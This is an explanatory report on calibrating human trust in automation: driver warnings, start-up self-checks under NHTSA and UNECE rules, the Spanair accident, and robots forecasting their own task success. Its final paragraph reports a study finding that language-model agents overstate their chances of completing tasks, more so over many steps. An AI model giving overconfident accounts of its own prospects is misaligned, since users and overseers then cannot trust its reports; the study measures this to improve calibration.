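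The screen showed all participants the drone's current reliability throughout, but for many of them this was evidently not enough to break a habit. Even with the message, people left half of the storm inspections to a drone that was right only half the time. Okamura and Yamada tested for changes within each group but did not compare the groups directly, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Choices are an imperfect guide to trust. People may choose automatic inspection because it is quicker or less tiring, or because they underrate themselves. Someone who expects to be right only 40% of the time would choose a drone that is right 50% of the time, even if they judged the drone perfectly. The message would still be good advice, since most people are right more than half the time, but this person would have chosen the drone because of low self-confidence, not overtrust.

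The method also depends on knowing how well the system is working. The experimenters set the drone's accuracy themselves, but a car may not detect that its camera is performing poorly. If a driver sensibly took over in snow, the car would then treat them as undertrusting and encourage them to hand back control.

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a similar method into a chatbot and tested it with 15 people on hiring, financial and legal tasks. At each step $t$, the software calculates the gap

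$$\Delta_t = H_t - M_t$$

where $H_t$ is an estimate of the user's trust and $M_t$ is an estimate of the system's trustworthiness, both between 0 and 1. A gap above a threshold $\tau$ counts as overtrust, and a gap below $-\tau$ counts as undertrust. The threshold was 0.08 for hiring, 0.07 for finance and 0.06 for legal tasks, which the designers considered the riskiest.

In the trust estimate, whether users accepted each answer had a weight of about 85%, and their own ratings made up the rest. The trustworthiness estimate started at 0.925, the underlying model's score on a general benchmark. A hidden observer, who sometimes planted flaws in the answers, then recorded good and bad events that raised or lowered this estimate.

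In one legal session, a planted flaw lowered the software's estimate of trustworthiness from 0.730 to 0.492. Its estimate of the user's trust was still 0.876, so the gap was 0.384, far above the threshold. At the next step the trust estimate fell to 0.650, which narrowed the gap to 0.158. Much of the original gap came from timing, because the software lowered its trustworthiness estimate before the user saw the flawed answer but updated its trust estimate only after the user had rated it. For one step, it therefore recorded the user as overtrusting before they had a chance to notice the flaw.

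The starting value caused a more lasting error. Participants' initial trust averaged 0.658, with a maximum of 0.746, so the software classed all 15 as undertrusting before they had asked anything. Its standard response to undertrust was to tell users that the system performs well in general and that they can rely on it. This message could cause overtrust, because a general benchmark score is weak evidence that a chatbot will get a particular legal question right.

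The software found a gap beyond the threshold in 103 of 144 steps. Its fixed message for overtrust, a request to verify the output, seemed to do very little. When the message appeared alone, the trust estimate stayed the same in 21 of 26 steps. Correcting the chatbot's answer during overtrust narrowed the gap all six times, but the software counts a correction as evidence that the system is more trustworthy, so the gap could close without the user becoming more careful. Ding and colleagues present these results as a test of their software, not of its effect on users, because the observer chose when to intervene.

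Carmakers could look for other signs of trust. *From Overtrust to Distrust* found that drivers who reported more trust did more of a side task. It found no clear sign that they took over more slowly, but it tested only 26 drivers. Zhang and colleagues trained a model that predicted drivers' trust with 86% accuracy from personal details and the vehicle's movements. These signs can have other causes, such as an urgent email or a driver's usual driving style. For now, carmakers could use them to decide how strongly to warn about a limit that the car has already detected. Using them to tell drivers to trust the car more would be much riskier.

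### Uncertainty in a chatbot's answers

A chatbot can include a warning in its answer, either in words ("I'm not sure about this date") or as a number ("70% confident"). Numbers are easier to test, because if the chatbot is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it labels "70% confident" will be right. Words fit more naturally into a conversation, but two readers may understand "probably" differently.

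Stating uncertainty may raise people's trust rather than make them more cautious. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, the observer twice prompted the chatbot to state its limits. The user's estimated trust rose both times, by an average of 0.13, and one of those users was already overtrusting. Two cases are too few to establish an effect, but the questioning face tested by Beller and colleagues also raised trust while making drivers more aware that the automation could fail. People may reasonably think better of a system that admits its limits.

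Average trust is therefore a poor measure of whether such statements work. Designers should instead measure whether users check doubtful answers more often than confident ones. A caution attached to every answer doesn't show users which answers to check.

### A warning specified in full

The table below specifies a warning for lane markings that disappear under snow, as in the opening example. The system is hypothetical, and a manufacturer would have to test all the figures.

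| Element | Specification |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The camera has found both lane lines in fewer than 80% of frames over the last 10 seconds, or has found neither line for half a second |
| Signal | An orange symbol of hands on a steering wheel, close to the driver's view of the road, with a two-second beep |
| Wording | "Lane lines unclear. Steer now." |
| Timing | The warning starts immediately. The car keeps helping to steer for at least 6 more seconds, using road edges and the vehicle ahead |
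| Action | Hold the wheel and steer. Light but deliberate steering gives the driver full control, and a short tone confirms it |
| If the driver does not respond | After 3 seconds the beep repeats and the wheel vibrates. After 6 seconds the car slows down with its hazard lights on |
| End condition | Once the driver has control, a grey "Lane keeping unavailable" symbol replaces the warning. It goes out when the camera has found both lines in at least 95% of frames for two minutes. The driver must then switch lane keeping back on |

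The 80% rule suits snow that settles gradually, because it triggers the warning while some of the markings are still visible. If the markings all vanished at once, this rule alone would take about two seconds to trigger the warning. At 110 km/h, the car would travel about 60 metres in that time, which is as far ahead as its camera can see the markings. The half-second rule cuts that distance to about 15 metres.

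The car can keep steering for six seconds only if it has something else to follow, such as a road edge or a vehicle ahead. On an empty road in deep snow, it may find neither. It should then start slowing down as soon as the warning begins, and the maker should record the shorter warning time in its inventory.

The message mentions the lane lines and not the snow because the camera can detect that the lines are missing but may not be able to identify the cause. Worn paint or low sun would produce the same message, and the driver would need to respond the same way.

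## Designing the start-up self-check

The start-up self-check has to cover everything a warning depends on, including the camera, the software and the dashboard symbol. Designers have to decide which faults to look for before departure and which to leave until the car is moving. The self-check also has to report a pass without suggesting that the road ahead is safe.

### Power-up, user-initiated and continuous tests

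A built-in test is a test that a system runs on itself. A power-up test is a built-in test that runs automatically each time the system starts. In a car, the power-up test runs while the car is standing still, so it can do things that would be dangerous on the road, such as moving the steering motor or overwriting memory. However, it must finish within a few seconds because the driver is waiting to leave.

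A user-initiated test runs on request, usually from a mechanic or a driver who suspects a fault. It can take several minutes and include steps for the driver, such as wiping a lens.

A continuous test runs while the system operates, so it can find faults that begin after departure. It must not disturb the driving, so it mostly compares signals that should agree, such as the car's speed measured at the wheels and by satellite positioning.

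The power-up test could check the camera heater that failed overnight by sending a brief current through it and measuring that current. A mechanic's test could run the heater for three minutes and check that the lens warms up. The continuous test could monitor the current whenever the heater is on. The maker should record which of these tests cover each component fault in the inventory, and list any fault without a test as undetectable.

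### The order of the tests

Most tests rely on parts that an earlier test has checked. A pass from the camera test means little if faulty memory could have changed the result. This order suits a car with driver assistance:

1. Test the warning indicators. The car needs them to report every later failure. The fault symbol should come on as soon as the car has power and stay on until the computer switches it off. If the computer never starts, the driver then sees a fault symbol instead of a blank dashboard.

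2. Test the processor and memory. The computer does a calculation with a known answer, writes patterns to its memory and reads them back. It also calculates a checksum of the stored software, a short number that almost any damage to the file would change. A separate timer reports a fault if the computer stops responding.

3. Test the sensors and actuators (the motors and valves that move the steering and brakes). The computer can check that the camera is sending new frames and that the picture isn't black or badly blurred. It can also turn the steering motor slightly and measure the movement.

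4. Check the software and model versions. An undamaged file can still be the wrong file. After a repair, a car might have a new camera with the old camera's settings, or a new lane-finding model with a warning threshold calibrated for the previous one. The computer compares what it finds with a list of combinations that the maker has tested.

5. Run known test inputs with known answers. The computer gives the model perhaps 20 stored pictures and compares its outputs with those the maker recorded. This follows the version check because the right outputs depend on the version.

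6. Compare present conditions with the operating domain. The car checks the temperature, light, rain, location and, if it has a data connection, the forecast for the route. This comes last because it needs working sensors and because its result goes out of date soonest.

Some of the stored pictures should show unfamiliar scenes, such as the street art that a model labelled as a bus. The unfamiliar-input detector should give these a high score. Without them, a broken detector that gave every picture a low score would pass the self-check.

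The stored pictures can also test the whole path from the model to the dashboard. If the computer repeatedly shows the model a picture of a road without lane lines for half a second, the "Lane lines unclear" warning should come on. The car should clearly label the warning as a test so that the driver doesn't mistake it for a real one.

The stored pictures bypass the lens, so the check cannot detect dirt on it. Correct outputs show only that the model still works as it did when the maker recorded those outputs, with the same gaps in what it can generalise to. Predicting how well it will do on today's journey requires a different kind of assessment.

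### The lamp check in the US stability-control rule

The US rule for electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to help a driver keep control in a skid, includes a simple start-up check. NHTSA's *Standard No. 126; Electronic stability control systems* (2014), codified at 49 CFR 571.126, requires a telltale, a dashboard light that comes on when a fault affects the system's signals. The telltale must also light "as a check of lamp function", either when the driver switches the ignition on or at a check position just before the engine starts.

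The lamp check has stayed the same in later versions. Transport Canada's *Technical Standards Document No. 126, Revision 3* (2025) reproduces the US text as revised to July 2022, with Canadian changes marked, and has the same wording. Carmakers selling in the United States should check for amendments after July 2022.

Lighting the lamp at every start lets the driver tell a dead lamp from a healthy system. However, the driver has to notice one symbol missing from a group that lights up together, which is easy to overlook once starting the car is routine. The standard does not require the car to detect a dead lamp, but a maker could add this by measuring the current through the lamp.

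The check may also cover less than it appears to. While NHTSA was writing the rule in 2007, the parts supplier TRW Automotive pointed out that the instrument panel controls the indicator lamps in most cars. TRW asked NHTSA to confirm that any system in the car could run the lamp check, and NHTSA did. A lamp can therefore light at ignition even if the stability-control computer has lost its connection to the instrument panel.

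Toyota described a similar gap in its own cars. A single computer ran both stability control and the antilock brakes, and if it lost power, only the antilock lamp came on. The stability-control lamp could presumably still have passed its lamp check. NHTSA allowed carmakers to use the antilock lamp to signal this fault until September 2011.

Telltales in a "common space" are exempt from the lamp check. eCFR's *Standard No. 101; Controls and displays* defines a common space as an area that can show several messages, but only one at a time, such as a message screen on the dashboard. NHTSA accepted carmakers' argument that if such a screen failed, all of it would be blank and the driver would notice.

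The argument works for a screen that goes completely dark, but not for one that has frozen on an old message or one that displays the radio station normally while never receiving the stability-control warning. Standard 101 requires a stability-control warning to replace any other message in its space, and bars it from sharing that space with certain other warnings, such as those for airbag faults. These rules stop messages from hiding one another, but they cannot help if the warning never reaches the screen.

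The maker therefore needs another way to prove that the display works. At each start-up, the stability-control computer could send a test message to the screen, and the screen could return a checksum of the picture it is showing. A small moving symbol would also show the driver that the picture has not frozen.

### Faults that appear only when the car moves

NHTSA proposed testing the fault warning on a parked car, with the ignition on for up to two minutes. Honda objected that the system can detect some faults only in motion, such as damage to the part that generates the wheel-speed signal. Continental, a parts supplier, added that the system sometimes has to compare sensor readings that only driving produces. Honda wanted to limit the test to faults that the system could detect in a parked car. NHTSA refused and adopted a driving test that carmakers' trade associations had suggested.

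In the version Transport Canada reproduces, testers disconnect a component, start the car and bring it to about 48 km/h. They drive for at least two minutes, making at least one left turn, one right turn and one brake application. The telltale must light within two minutes of the car reaching that speed. The testers then switch off the car, wait five minutes and restart it, and the telltale must light again. Finally, they reconnect the component and repeat the drive to confirm that the telltale goes out.

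Turns matter to the self-check because a sensor that measures the car's rotation should read zero on a straight road, so a sensor stuck at zero appears to work until the first bend. In the bend, its reading should agree with the steering angle and with the difference in speed between the left and right wheels.

For two minutes, or 1.6 kilometres at 48 km/h, an unlit telltale may mean either that the system is healthy or that it has not finished checking. In *Interpretation ID* (2007), a letter to General Motors, NHTSA acknowledged that a system that is not yet fully operational may be unable to detect a fault "or the absence of a malfunction". It also confirmed that the telltale need not light the instant a fault occurs.

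Some tests can run only while the car is moving, so a start-up check should be able to report "still checking" as well as "passed" and "failed". A grey symbol that stays on until these tests are complete would show that the check is unfinished. The car should also store any fault from the previous drive. Otherwise, a driver could clear the warning by switching the car off and on, and the warning would stay off until the car had moved far enough to detect the fault again.

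NHTSA could accept some delay because stability control is a backup. It argued that drivers would not depend on the system in ordinary driving, so a driver whose system had failed would be at no more risk than someone in an older car without it. The argument would not hold for a system that steers while the driver looks at something else.

### UN Regulation 157 and the passed self-check

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself within a lane at up to 130 km/h. The system may operate only on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited and opposing traffic is physically separated. The driver must remain available to take over. The details below come from the 01 series of amendments, in force since 4 January 2023, so manufacturers should check for later changes.

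Automated lane keeping must be off whenever the driver starts the car, while stability control generally has to return to its normal working mode. The difference makes sense because stability control can help a driver who has forgotten it exists, but a driver needs to know when the car is steering.

The driver can then switch the system on only if several conditions hold. Two of these are that no failure affects the system's safe operation and that there is "positive confirmation of system self-check". Because the second condition is separate, a system that is still checking itself must stay off even if it has no known failure. The other conditions concern the driver, the road, the surroundings and the car's data recorder. If any condition stops holding during the drive, the system must, in general, immediately ask the driver to take over.

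UNECE defines the self-check as a function that continuously checks for failures and verifies the sensors' detection range. In its example, after starting, the system should have detected at least one object at or beyond the manufacturer's declared distance. If that distance is 120 metres, a car in a garage cannot complete the test when the farthest object it can detect is the door. It can pass later, on the way to the motorway, by detecting a van 130 metres ahead.

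Detecting a real object tests the lens, sensor and software together, which stored pictures cannot do. But a single detection is weak evidence, because a van is easier to recognise than a motorcycle, and dirt or fog could reduce the detection range ten minutes later. UNECE gives detecting one object only as an example, so a manufacturer could require several detections of objects of different sizes and repeat the test throughout the drive.

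If the sensors cannot reach the declared range, the system may still be able to operate at a lower speed. UNECE defines a maximum operational speed, which the system sets according to its sensors and surroundings. For example, suppose the car takes half a second to react to a stationary obstacle and then slows by 5 metres per second every second. UNECE classes any harder braking as an emergency manoeuvre. The highest speed $v$ at which the car can stop within a detection range $d$ is then given by

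$$0.5v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 5} = d$$

The limit is about 116 km/h with a range of 120 metres and about 93 km/h with a range of 80 metres. With the shorter range, the car could therefore offer lane keeping up to 90 km/h and tell the driver why.

### How often to test: Spanair flight 5022

A test result becomes less informative over time because parts can fail after the test. This is especially dangerous for a warning system, since a failure may go unnoticed until the warning is needed.

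Many airliners have a take-off warning that sounds if the pilots start to take off with the wings wrongly set. Before take-off, pilots normally extend panels called flaps and slats, which give the wings more lift at low speed. On 20 August 2008, the warning on a Spanair MD-82 did not sound when the pilots began their take-off from Madrid with the flaps and slats retracted. The aircraft took off and crashed, killing 154 of the 172 people on board.

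The official account is *Report A-032/2008* (2011) by CIAIAC, Spain's civil aviation accident commission. According to a summary by Lacagnina (2012), the crew had abandoned an earlier take-off because of a high temperature reading and returned to have the problem fixed. They taxied out again after an hour's delay, skipped important checklist items and did not extend the flaps and slats. According to the Aviation Safety Network, the investigators named the warning's failure to sound as a contributing factor but could not reliably establish its cause.

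A similar accident had happened 21 years earlier, in 1987, when a Northwest Airlines crew tried to take off in the same family of aircraft without extending the flaps and slats, and the warning had no electrical power. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, then recommended that crews test the warning before each flight. Defense Daily reports that all US operators had added this test to their checklists by May 1988, but that the checklist for the Spanair aircraft did not reflect the recommendation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has since made the test compulsory before every flight, according to a notice from the FAA, the US aviation regulator.

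Suppose a warning fails on average once in 10,000 flights and the aircraft makes six flights a day. If the crew tests it only before the first flight, the chance that it has failed by the start of the sixth is about 5 in 10,000, and the average across the day's flights is 2.5 in 10,000. If the crew tests it before every flight, they miss only failures that occur between the test and take-off.

Nobody knows whether another test would have saved the Spanair flight. The warning may have failed after the crew's last chance to test it, and a crew that skipped other checklist items might also have skipped the test. An automatic test at least removes the second problem, because it doesn't depend on the people whose mistakes the warning is meant to catch. A car should run its warning test automatically at every start, and again after a repair or software update.

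The test also has to include the signals that can keep a warning silent. CIAIAC's *Report IN 022 2007* describes an earlier take-off from Lanzarote with the flaps and slats retracted. The take-off warning did not sound because it works only on the ground, and an open circuit breaker had kept the aircraft in flight mode since a maintenance check the night before. The crew had trouble finding the breaker because the white area that shows it is open had turned greyish from frequent use.

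At Lanzarote, the warning itself may have been working, so a test that only sounded the alarm could have missed the fault. A test that reproduced a take-off with the flaps retracted should have revealed it. Cars also rely on signals that can suppress warnings. For example, if the software suppresses lane warnings below 20 km/h, a speed reading stuck at zero would silence them on a motorway. The maker should list every signal that can suppress a warning and check each one, in some cases after the car has started moving.

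### What a pass is worth

Suppose that in 1,000 starts, 10 cars have a fault and the self-check finds 9 of them. Another 20 starts lead into unfamiliar conditions that the check cannot detect. Before the check, the risk of a problem is 30 in 1,000, or 3%. If the check never fails a healthy car, 991 cars pass, of which one has a fault and 20 will meet unfamiliar conditions. The risk after a pass is 21 in 991, or about 2.1%.

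The check has cut the risk of an equipment fault by about nine tenths, from 1% to 0.1%, but the total risk by less than a third. A driver who reads "all clear" on the dashboard could easily assume that the total risk has fallen just as much.

Test coverage is the share of possible faults that a check can detect, which is 90% here. If $c$ is the coverage, $f$ the share of starts with a fault and $u$ the share that lead into unfamiliar conditions, the risk after a pass is

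$$\frac{(1-c)f + u}{1 - cf}$$

This assumes that no start has both problems. The table shows what happens when the check or the conditions change.

| Per 1,000 starts | Cars that pass | Problems among them | Risk after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check described above | 991 | 21 | 2.1% |
| The check finds all 10 faults | 990 | 20 | 2.0% |
| The check finds 9 faults, and a forecast identifies 10 of the 20 unfamiliar journeys | 981 | 11 | 1.1% |
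| The original check in a snowy month, with 100 unfamiliar journeys | 991 | 101 | 10.2% |

Finding the last fault barely changes the risk, while a forecast that identifies half of the unfamiliar journeys almost halves it. A maker whose equipment tests already cover most faults would therefore probably reduce the risk more by improving its route information than by adding equipment tests. Passing the same self-check is also much weaker evidence of safety in a snowy month, when the risk is almost five times as high.

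The maker should weight coverage by how often each fault occurs. A check might detect 95 of 100 listed types of fault, but if the other five types cause half of all failures, it will find only half of the faulty cars. The maker can measure coverage by planting faults and counting how many the check finds. Researchers have done the same with anaesthesia machines in hospitals, counting how many of the planted faults anaesthetists found before use. This method can overestimate coverage if engineers plant only the faults they know how to create.

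The calculation so far has assumed that healthy cars never fail the check. A check of 100 separate tests, each with a 0.1% chance of wrongly reporting a fault, would fail about 9.5% of healthy cars. Over 1,000 starts, it would produce about 94 false failures and only 9 true ones. Drivers would soon learn to restart the car until the message went away.

Repeating a failed test before reporting it greatly reduces false alarms. If false failures are random glitches, a given test will fail twice in a row by chance only once in a million times, so with 100 tests this will happen in about one of every 10,000 starts. But a loose connector can also make a test fail once and then pass, so the car should record the first failure and report a fault if the same test keeps failing on different days.

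### Allowing, restricting or refusing operation

After the check, the car can allow, restrict or block use of the system. The table gives examples for an imaginary lane-keeping system that requires the driver to watch the road.

| Result | Decision | Message |
|---|---|---|
| All tests passed and conditions suitable | Allow | "No equipment faults found. Watch the road." |
| Moving tests unfinished | Refuse for now | "Checking sensors. Please steer." |
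| Detection range down to 80 metres | Restrict | "Sensor range reduced. Available up to 90 km/h." |
| Snow forecast later on the route | Restrict | "Available for the next 40 km. Snow forecast after that." |
| Camera heater broken | Restrict | "Camera heater fault. Available only in warm, dry weather." |
| Warning symbol or unfamiliar-input detector broken | Refuse | "Lane keeping unavailable. Warning system fault." |

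The "allow" message mentions equipment because most of the tests cover equipment. None of the trust experiments described earlier isolated the effect of a start-up check, so they cannot show whether this wording prevents overtrust. The maker would have to compare it with a plain "all clear" and with no message.

Self-driving mode should not turn on if a warning indicator is broken, even if the car can still steer properly, because the driver could no longer assume that no warning means no fault. If the dashboard screen has failed, the car needs another way to alert the driver, such as a sound or a separate fault lamp. The driver should still be able to drive the car by hand in every case.

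If automated lane keeping does not turn on when the driver presses the button, UNECE requires at least a visual message that it is unavailable, but the clause does not require a reason. Makers should give one anyway, because a driver can clean a dirty sensor in a minute but can do nothing about being on the wrong kind of road. Without a reason, the driver may keep pressing the button in both cases.

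A fault message may also lead drivers to make things worse. Honda told NHTSA that some drivers might respond to a stability-control fault by pressing the "off" button, even though part of the system could still be working. NHTSA agreed that manufacturers could disable the button in that situation. Telling drivers what still works and what to do next might prevent some of these mistakes.

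## Forecasting performance before each task

A machine can pass every hardware and software test at start-up and still be a bad choice for the job. Suppose a driverless delivery truck has to cross a city within an hour. Its cameras, brakes and software all work, and every road on the route is inside its operating domain, but roadworks on the way usually delay it by 20 minutes. The truck has no fault to report, but it will probably arrive late. It would be a sensible choice if the deadline were two hours.

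A pre-task self-assessment is a system's forecast of how well it will do on a particular task. A dispatcher who sees the forecast can approve the trip, change the deadline or send a human driver. The forecast comes before any work starts, when the plan is easiest to change, whereas a chatbot that states its uncertainty with an answer does so after the work is done.

### Factorized Machine Self-Confidence

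The best-developed method is Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a driverless truck carrying doughnuts. A motorcycle gang tries to intercept the truck, and roadside sensors give only a rough idea of where the gang is. A supervisor who knows little about the software must approve or cancel each trip before it starts. The method assesses the truck's prospects using five factors, shown here with examples of what could lower each one.

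| Factor | Question | What could lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Task interpretation | Has the software turned the user's request into the right goal? | The supervisor wants undamaged doughnuts, but the software aims only for speed |
| Model validity | Does the software's model of the world match reality? | The model assumes dry roads, and it is snowing |
| Solver quality | Can the planning software find a good plan with the time and computing power it has? | The truck has to leave before the planner has compared enough routes |
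| Expected outcome | If the truck follows its plan, how often will the result meet the user's standard? | Only one road leads to the destination, and the gang can block it |
| Past experience | How have this truck and similar ones done on similar tasks? | The gang caught two trucks on this road last week |

Some lists of the factors use "model quality" where this one uses "solver quality", which is confusing because other papers use "model quality" to mean model validity.

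Israelsen and colleagues worked out full calculations only for solver quality and expected outcome. The other factors are harder to measure. For example, nobody has a straightforward way to check that a model includes everything the user cares about. A display based on one or two factors should therefore name those factors rather than present the result as the system's overall confidence.

A low score on one factor can also be caused by a problem with another. In one simulation, the planner stopped before it had found a good plan, so every simulated trip went badly and the expected-outcome score fell to its minimum, as if the road network were impassable. In fact, the network had several escape routes, and the truck had good prospects there with a finished plan. A supervisor who saw only that score would have cancelled the trip, when the truck just needed more time to plan. Showing solver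 quality next to the score would have revealed the cause.

### Turning simulated trips into a forecast

To calculate the expected outcome, the software runs its plan many times in its model of the world, with different traffic and other chance events each time, and compares the results with a standard the user has set.

Suppose the dispatcher wants the truck to arrive within 60 minutes at least 90% of the time. The software simulates 100 deliveries, and 62 arrive on time. The forecast is therefore 62%, 28 percentage points below the standard, and the truck should report this shortfall.

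A hundred simulations give only an estimate of the truck's success rate. With 62 successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 71%, so more simulations would almost certainly not raise the forecast to 90%. With 88 successes, the interval would run from about 80% to 93%. Because that range includes the 90% standard, the software should simulate more trips before reporting whether the truck meets it.

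Israelsen and colleagues convert the results into a score between −1 and 1, which also reflects how far each result lands from the standard. Let $U$ be the average amount by which the trips beat the standard, counting trips that miss it as zero. Let $L$ be the average amount by which they fall short, counting trips that meet it as zero. The simplest version of the score is

$$I_O = \frac{U - L}{U + L}$$

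If the 62 on-time trips arrive 10 minutes early on average and the 38 late ones arrive 40 minutes late, $U$ is 0.62 × 10 = 6.2 and $L$ is 0.38 × 40 = 15.2, which gives a score of −0.42. If the late trips are only 5 minutes late, $L$ falls to 1.9 and the score rises to 0.53. On a five-word scale that experimenters have used with this method, the first score is "bad" and the second is "good", even though 62 trips arrive on time in both cases.

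Such a score suits a customer who minds a long delay much more than a short one. It suits a fixed deadline less well, because very early arrivals raise the score but don't shorten the delays of late trucks. Israelsen and colleagues point out that a moderately positive score can also hide a small chance of a very large loss.

For fixed deadlines, they describe a version that ignores the margins and counts only successes and failures. The 62 successes and 38 failures give (62 − 38) ÷ 100 = 0.24, which is "fair" on the same scale. The dispatcher's standard of 90% corresponds to 0.80, or "very good". A dispatcher who saw only the word "fair" might well approve the trip. The message "62 of 100 simulated deliveries arrived on time; you asked for 90" is better because it shows both the forecast and the standard.

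The software can also compare the same simulated trips with several standards. If 62 arrive within 60 minutes, 84 within 75 minutes and 93 within 90 minutes, the dispatcher can keep the truck and promise delivery within 90 minutes.

These forecasts are only as accurate as the model used to make them. If the model omits the roadworks, all 100 simulated trucks will drive past them at full speed. Simulating 10,000 trips would make the forecast more precise without correcting this error.

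### How people use the forecasts

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), 155 people recruited online guided a simulated robot across a grid. Entering a crater ended the task, and debris made the robot stray when it was driving itself. The map showed only the area around the robot and places it had already explored. Participants could let the robot drive, steer it themselves or abort.

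For some tasks, a message above the map gave the robot's confidence in reaching the goal, from "very bad" to "very good". One group got ratings based on 100 simulated runs of each task, and another got ratings picked at random. All participants also did tasks without a rating. Separately, the experimenters gave some people a robot that drove well and others one that chose half of its moves at random.

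Participants failed significantly less often with the simulation-based ratings than with no ratings. They also aborted more tasks, which was sometimes the right decision. Participants started each task with five bonus points and lost all five if they failed or three if they aborted. If the robot did all the driving, aborting was the better choice whenever the robot's chance of success was below 40%.

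Participants also steered more when the robot rated its prospects as poor, and left it in control more when it rated them as good. But they tended to follow the ratings whether or not these were accurate, and nobody had told them that some robots gave random ones. An inaccurate forecast can therefore lead people to hand over control in tasks where they should keep it.

Trust was slightly higher with the simulation-based ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant. How well the robot drove affected trust much more. Conlon and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire may have measured trust in the robot's driving more than trust in its reports.

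Their second paper, *'I'm Confident This Will End Poorly'* (2022), also describes an online navigation experiment. It reports better performance, better-informed choices about how much control to give the robot, and increased trust. Both papers come from the same team and use very similar tasks, so they are closer to one line of evidence than two. The effects on performance and control choices look fairly solid for this kind of task, but the effect on trust is uncertain.

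Israelsen and colleagues describe a similar experiment with the doughnut truck. The 255 participants approved or cancelled deliveries, with a heavy penalty if the gang caught a truck they had approved and a light one for cancelling. Those who saw both the expected outcome and the solver quality completed more deliveries on average, and reported slightly more trust, than those who saw only one or neither.

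A search-and-rescue experiment at Arizona State University, reported in Wolff (2022), *How Confidence Information Influences Trust and Reliance in Human-Robot Teams*, had a less encouraging result. Sixty-six volunteers took part in a simulated search of a damaged building. A robot, secretly controlled by an experimenter, examined each victim and recommended a level of medical help. Participants knew that its recommendations were right 70% of the time. In one of their two missions, they also saw the robot's confidence in each recommendation.

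According to the abstract, trust was higher with the confidence information, but the difference was small and not statistically significant. On a seven-point scale, average trust was 5.34 with the information and 5.20 without it in the first mission, and 5.14 and 5.09 in the second. Participants followed 70% to 72% of the recommendations in every condition.

Wolff takes this as a sign that reliance was well calibrated, because it matched the robot's accuracy. But the 70% of recommendations that people follow may not be the 70% that are correct. If someone accepted 70% of them at random, they would accept a correct recommendation in 49% of all decisions and reject an incorrect one in 9%, so only 58% of their decisions would be appropriate.

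The experiment was also a weak test of confidence reports. The confidence figures averaged 70%, but the experimenters randomised them from victim to victim, so a high figure did not mean the recommendation was more likely to be right, and participants lost nothing by ignoring the figures. In the grid experiments, by contrast, the simulation-based ratings contained information about each task that participants could not see on the map.

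### Updating the forecast during the task

A forecast can become outdated within minutes of departure. Repeating all the simulations every few seconds would keep it current but would take a lot of computing. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) uses a quick check to decide when a new forecast is worth computing.

The initial simulations predict where the robot should be at each moment. During the drive, the software compares the robot's actual position with the prediction and calculates a surprise index, which is the probability of all positions less likely than the observed one. An index near 1 means the robot is where the model predicted, and one near 0 means something unexpected has happened. For example, if the model predicts 20 metres along the path with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the robot is at 22 metres, the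 index is about 0.05. If the index falls below a threshold, the software adds any newly detected obstacles to its model and simulates the rest of the task again.

In the simulated tests, the robot had 60 seconds of driving time to reach its goal, and its first forecast gave it a high chance of success. It reached a patch of difficult ground after about 20 seconds and a wall across its path after about 40, neither of which was in its model. The correct forecast dropped at the difficult ground and fell almost to zero at the wall. Higher thresholds triggered more new forecasts, which followed these changes more closely but took more computing time.

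The quick check took 0.003 seconds on average, and a new forecast took 46 seconds. A slow robot can stop and wait for a new forecast, but a car on a motorway would travel about 1.4 kilometres in that time. A car would need much faster simulations, or it could use the quick check to warn the driver immediately and produce the new forecast later.

### Assumption-alignment tracking

A surprise index shows that the model no longer fits, but not why. Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, start instead from the assumptions that designers made when they wrote the robot's software. These cover both its inputs, for example that sensor readings vary little, and its outputs, for example that stationary objects stay in the same place on the robot's map. Designers write a small program to check each assumption during the task, and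 other programs to measure progress.

For the delivery truck, the list might begin like this:

| Assumption | Check during the trip |
|---|---|
| Position readings are steady | Compare satellite positions with the distance measured at the wheels |
| The truck responds to its controls | Compare the commanded steering and braking with the measured movement |
| Roads on the map are open | Look for barriers, closure signs and stationary queues |
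| Parked cars stay where the software placed them | Measure how far their positions jump between updates |
| The truck is on schedule | Compare its arrival time at each junction with the plan |

The software then searches its records for earlier trips with similar check results and adjusts the forecast based on how long they took. Suppose the trip normally takes 60 minutes. After 25 minutes, the truck would normally have 35 left, but its position readings have become unsteady and it has reached a closed road. If earlier trips with similar problems took 1.4 times as long as normal from that point, the new forecast is 25 + 1.4 × 35 = 74 minutes. The truck can send the dispatcher the forecast delay of 14 minutes and a list of the assumptions that have failed.

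Cao and colleagues tested the method on two simulated navigation tasks and on a real robot that arranged blocks on a table. In some tests, they changed the surroundings or the robot's hardware partway through. They report that it predicted performance accurately, but warn that writing the checks takes effort that designers could have spent making the robot better at its job.

Israelsen and colleagues raise a more basic objection. A complex system rests on a huge number of assumptions, and designers cannot list them all or know in advance which will matter. Checking them could take more computing power than the task itself. A broken assumption also doesn't always lead to failure. For example, the truck might succeed if the gang's motorcycles break down.

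The records of earlier trips partly resolve the last point. If trucks with unsteady position readings usually arrived on time anyway, the forecast will barely change when the position check fails. The records cannot help with an assumption that nobody listed, just as the maker's inventory cannot include limits that nobody has discovered.

Simulation can forecast performance on a task the system has never tried, provided the model is good. Assumption tracking can work without a detailed simulator, but it needs records of many past trips, including some that went wrong. A maker could start with simulation and give the records more weight as they grow. Cao and colleagues also suggest combining the two methods in future work.

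### Language-model agents

An agent built on a language model, such as a program that writes and tests code, can forecast its performance much more easily. The user asks how likely it is to finish the task, and it replies with a number. That number usually doesn't come from a simulation, so the only way to tell whether such forecasts predict success is to compare them with actual results.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident, though most predicted better than chance which tasks they were likely to complete. On tasks with many steps, several models became more overconfident as they progressed. Some models, but not all, made more realistic forecasts after failing.

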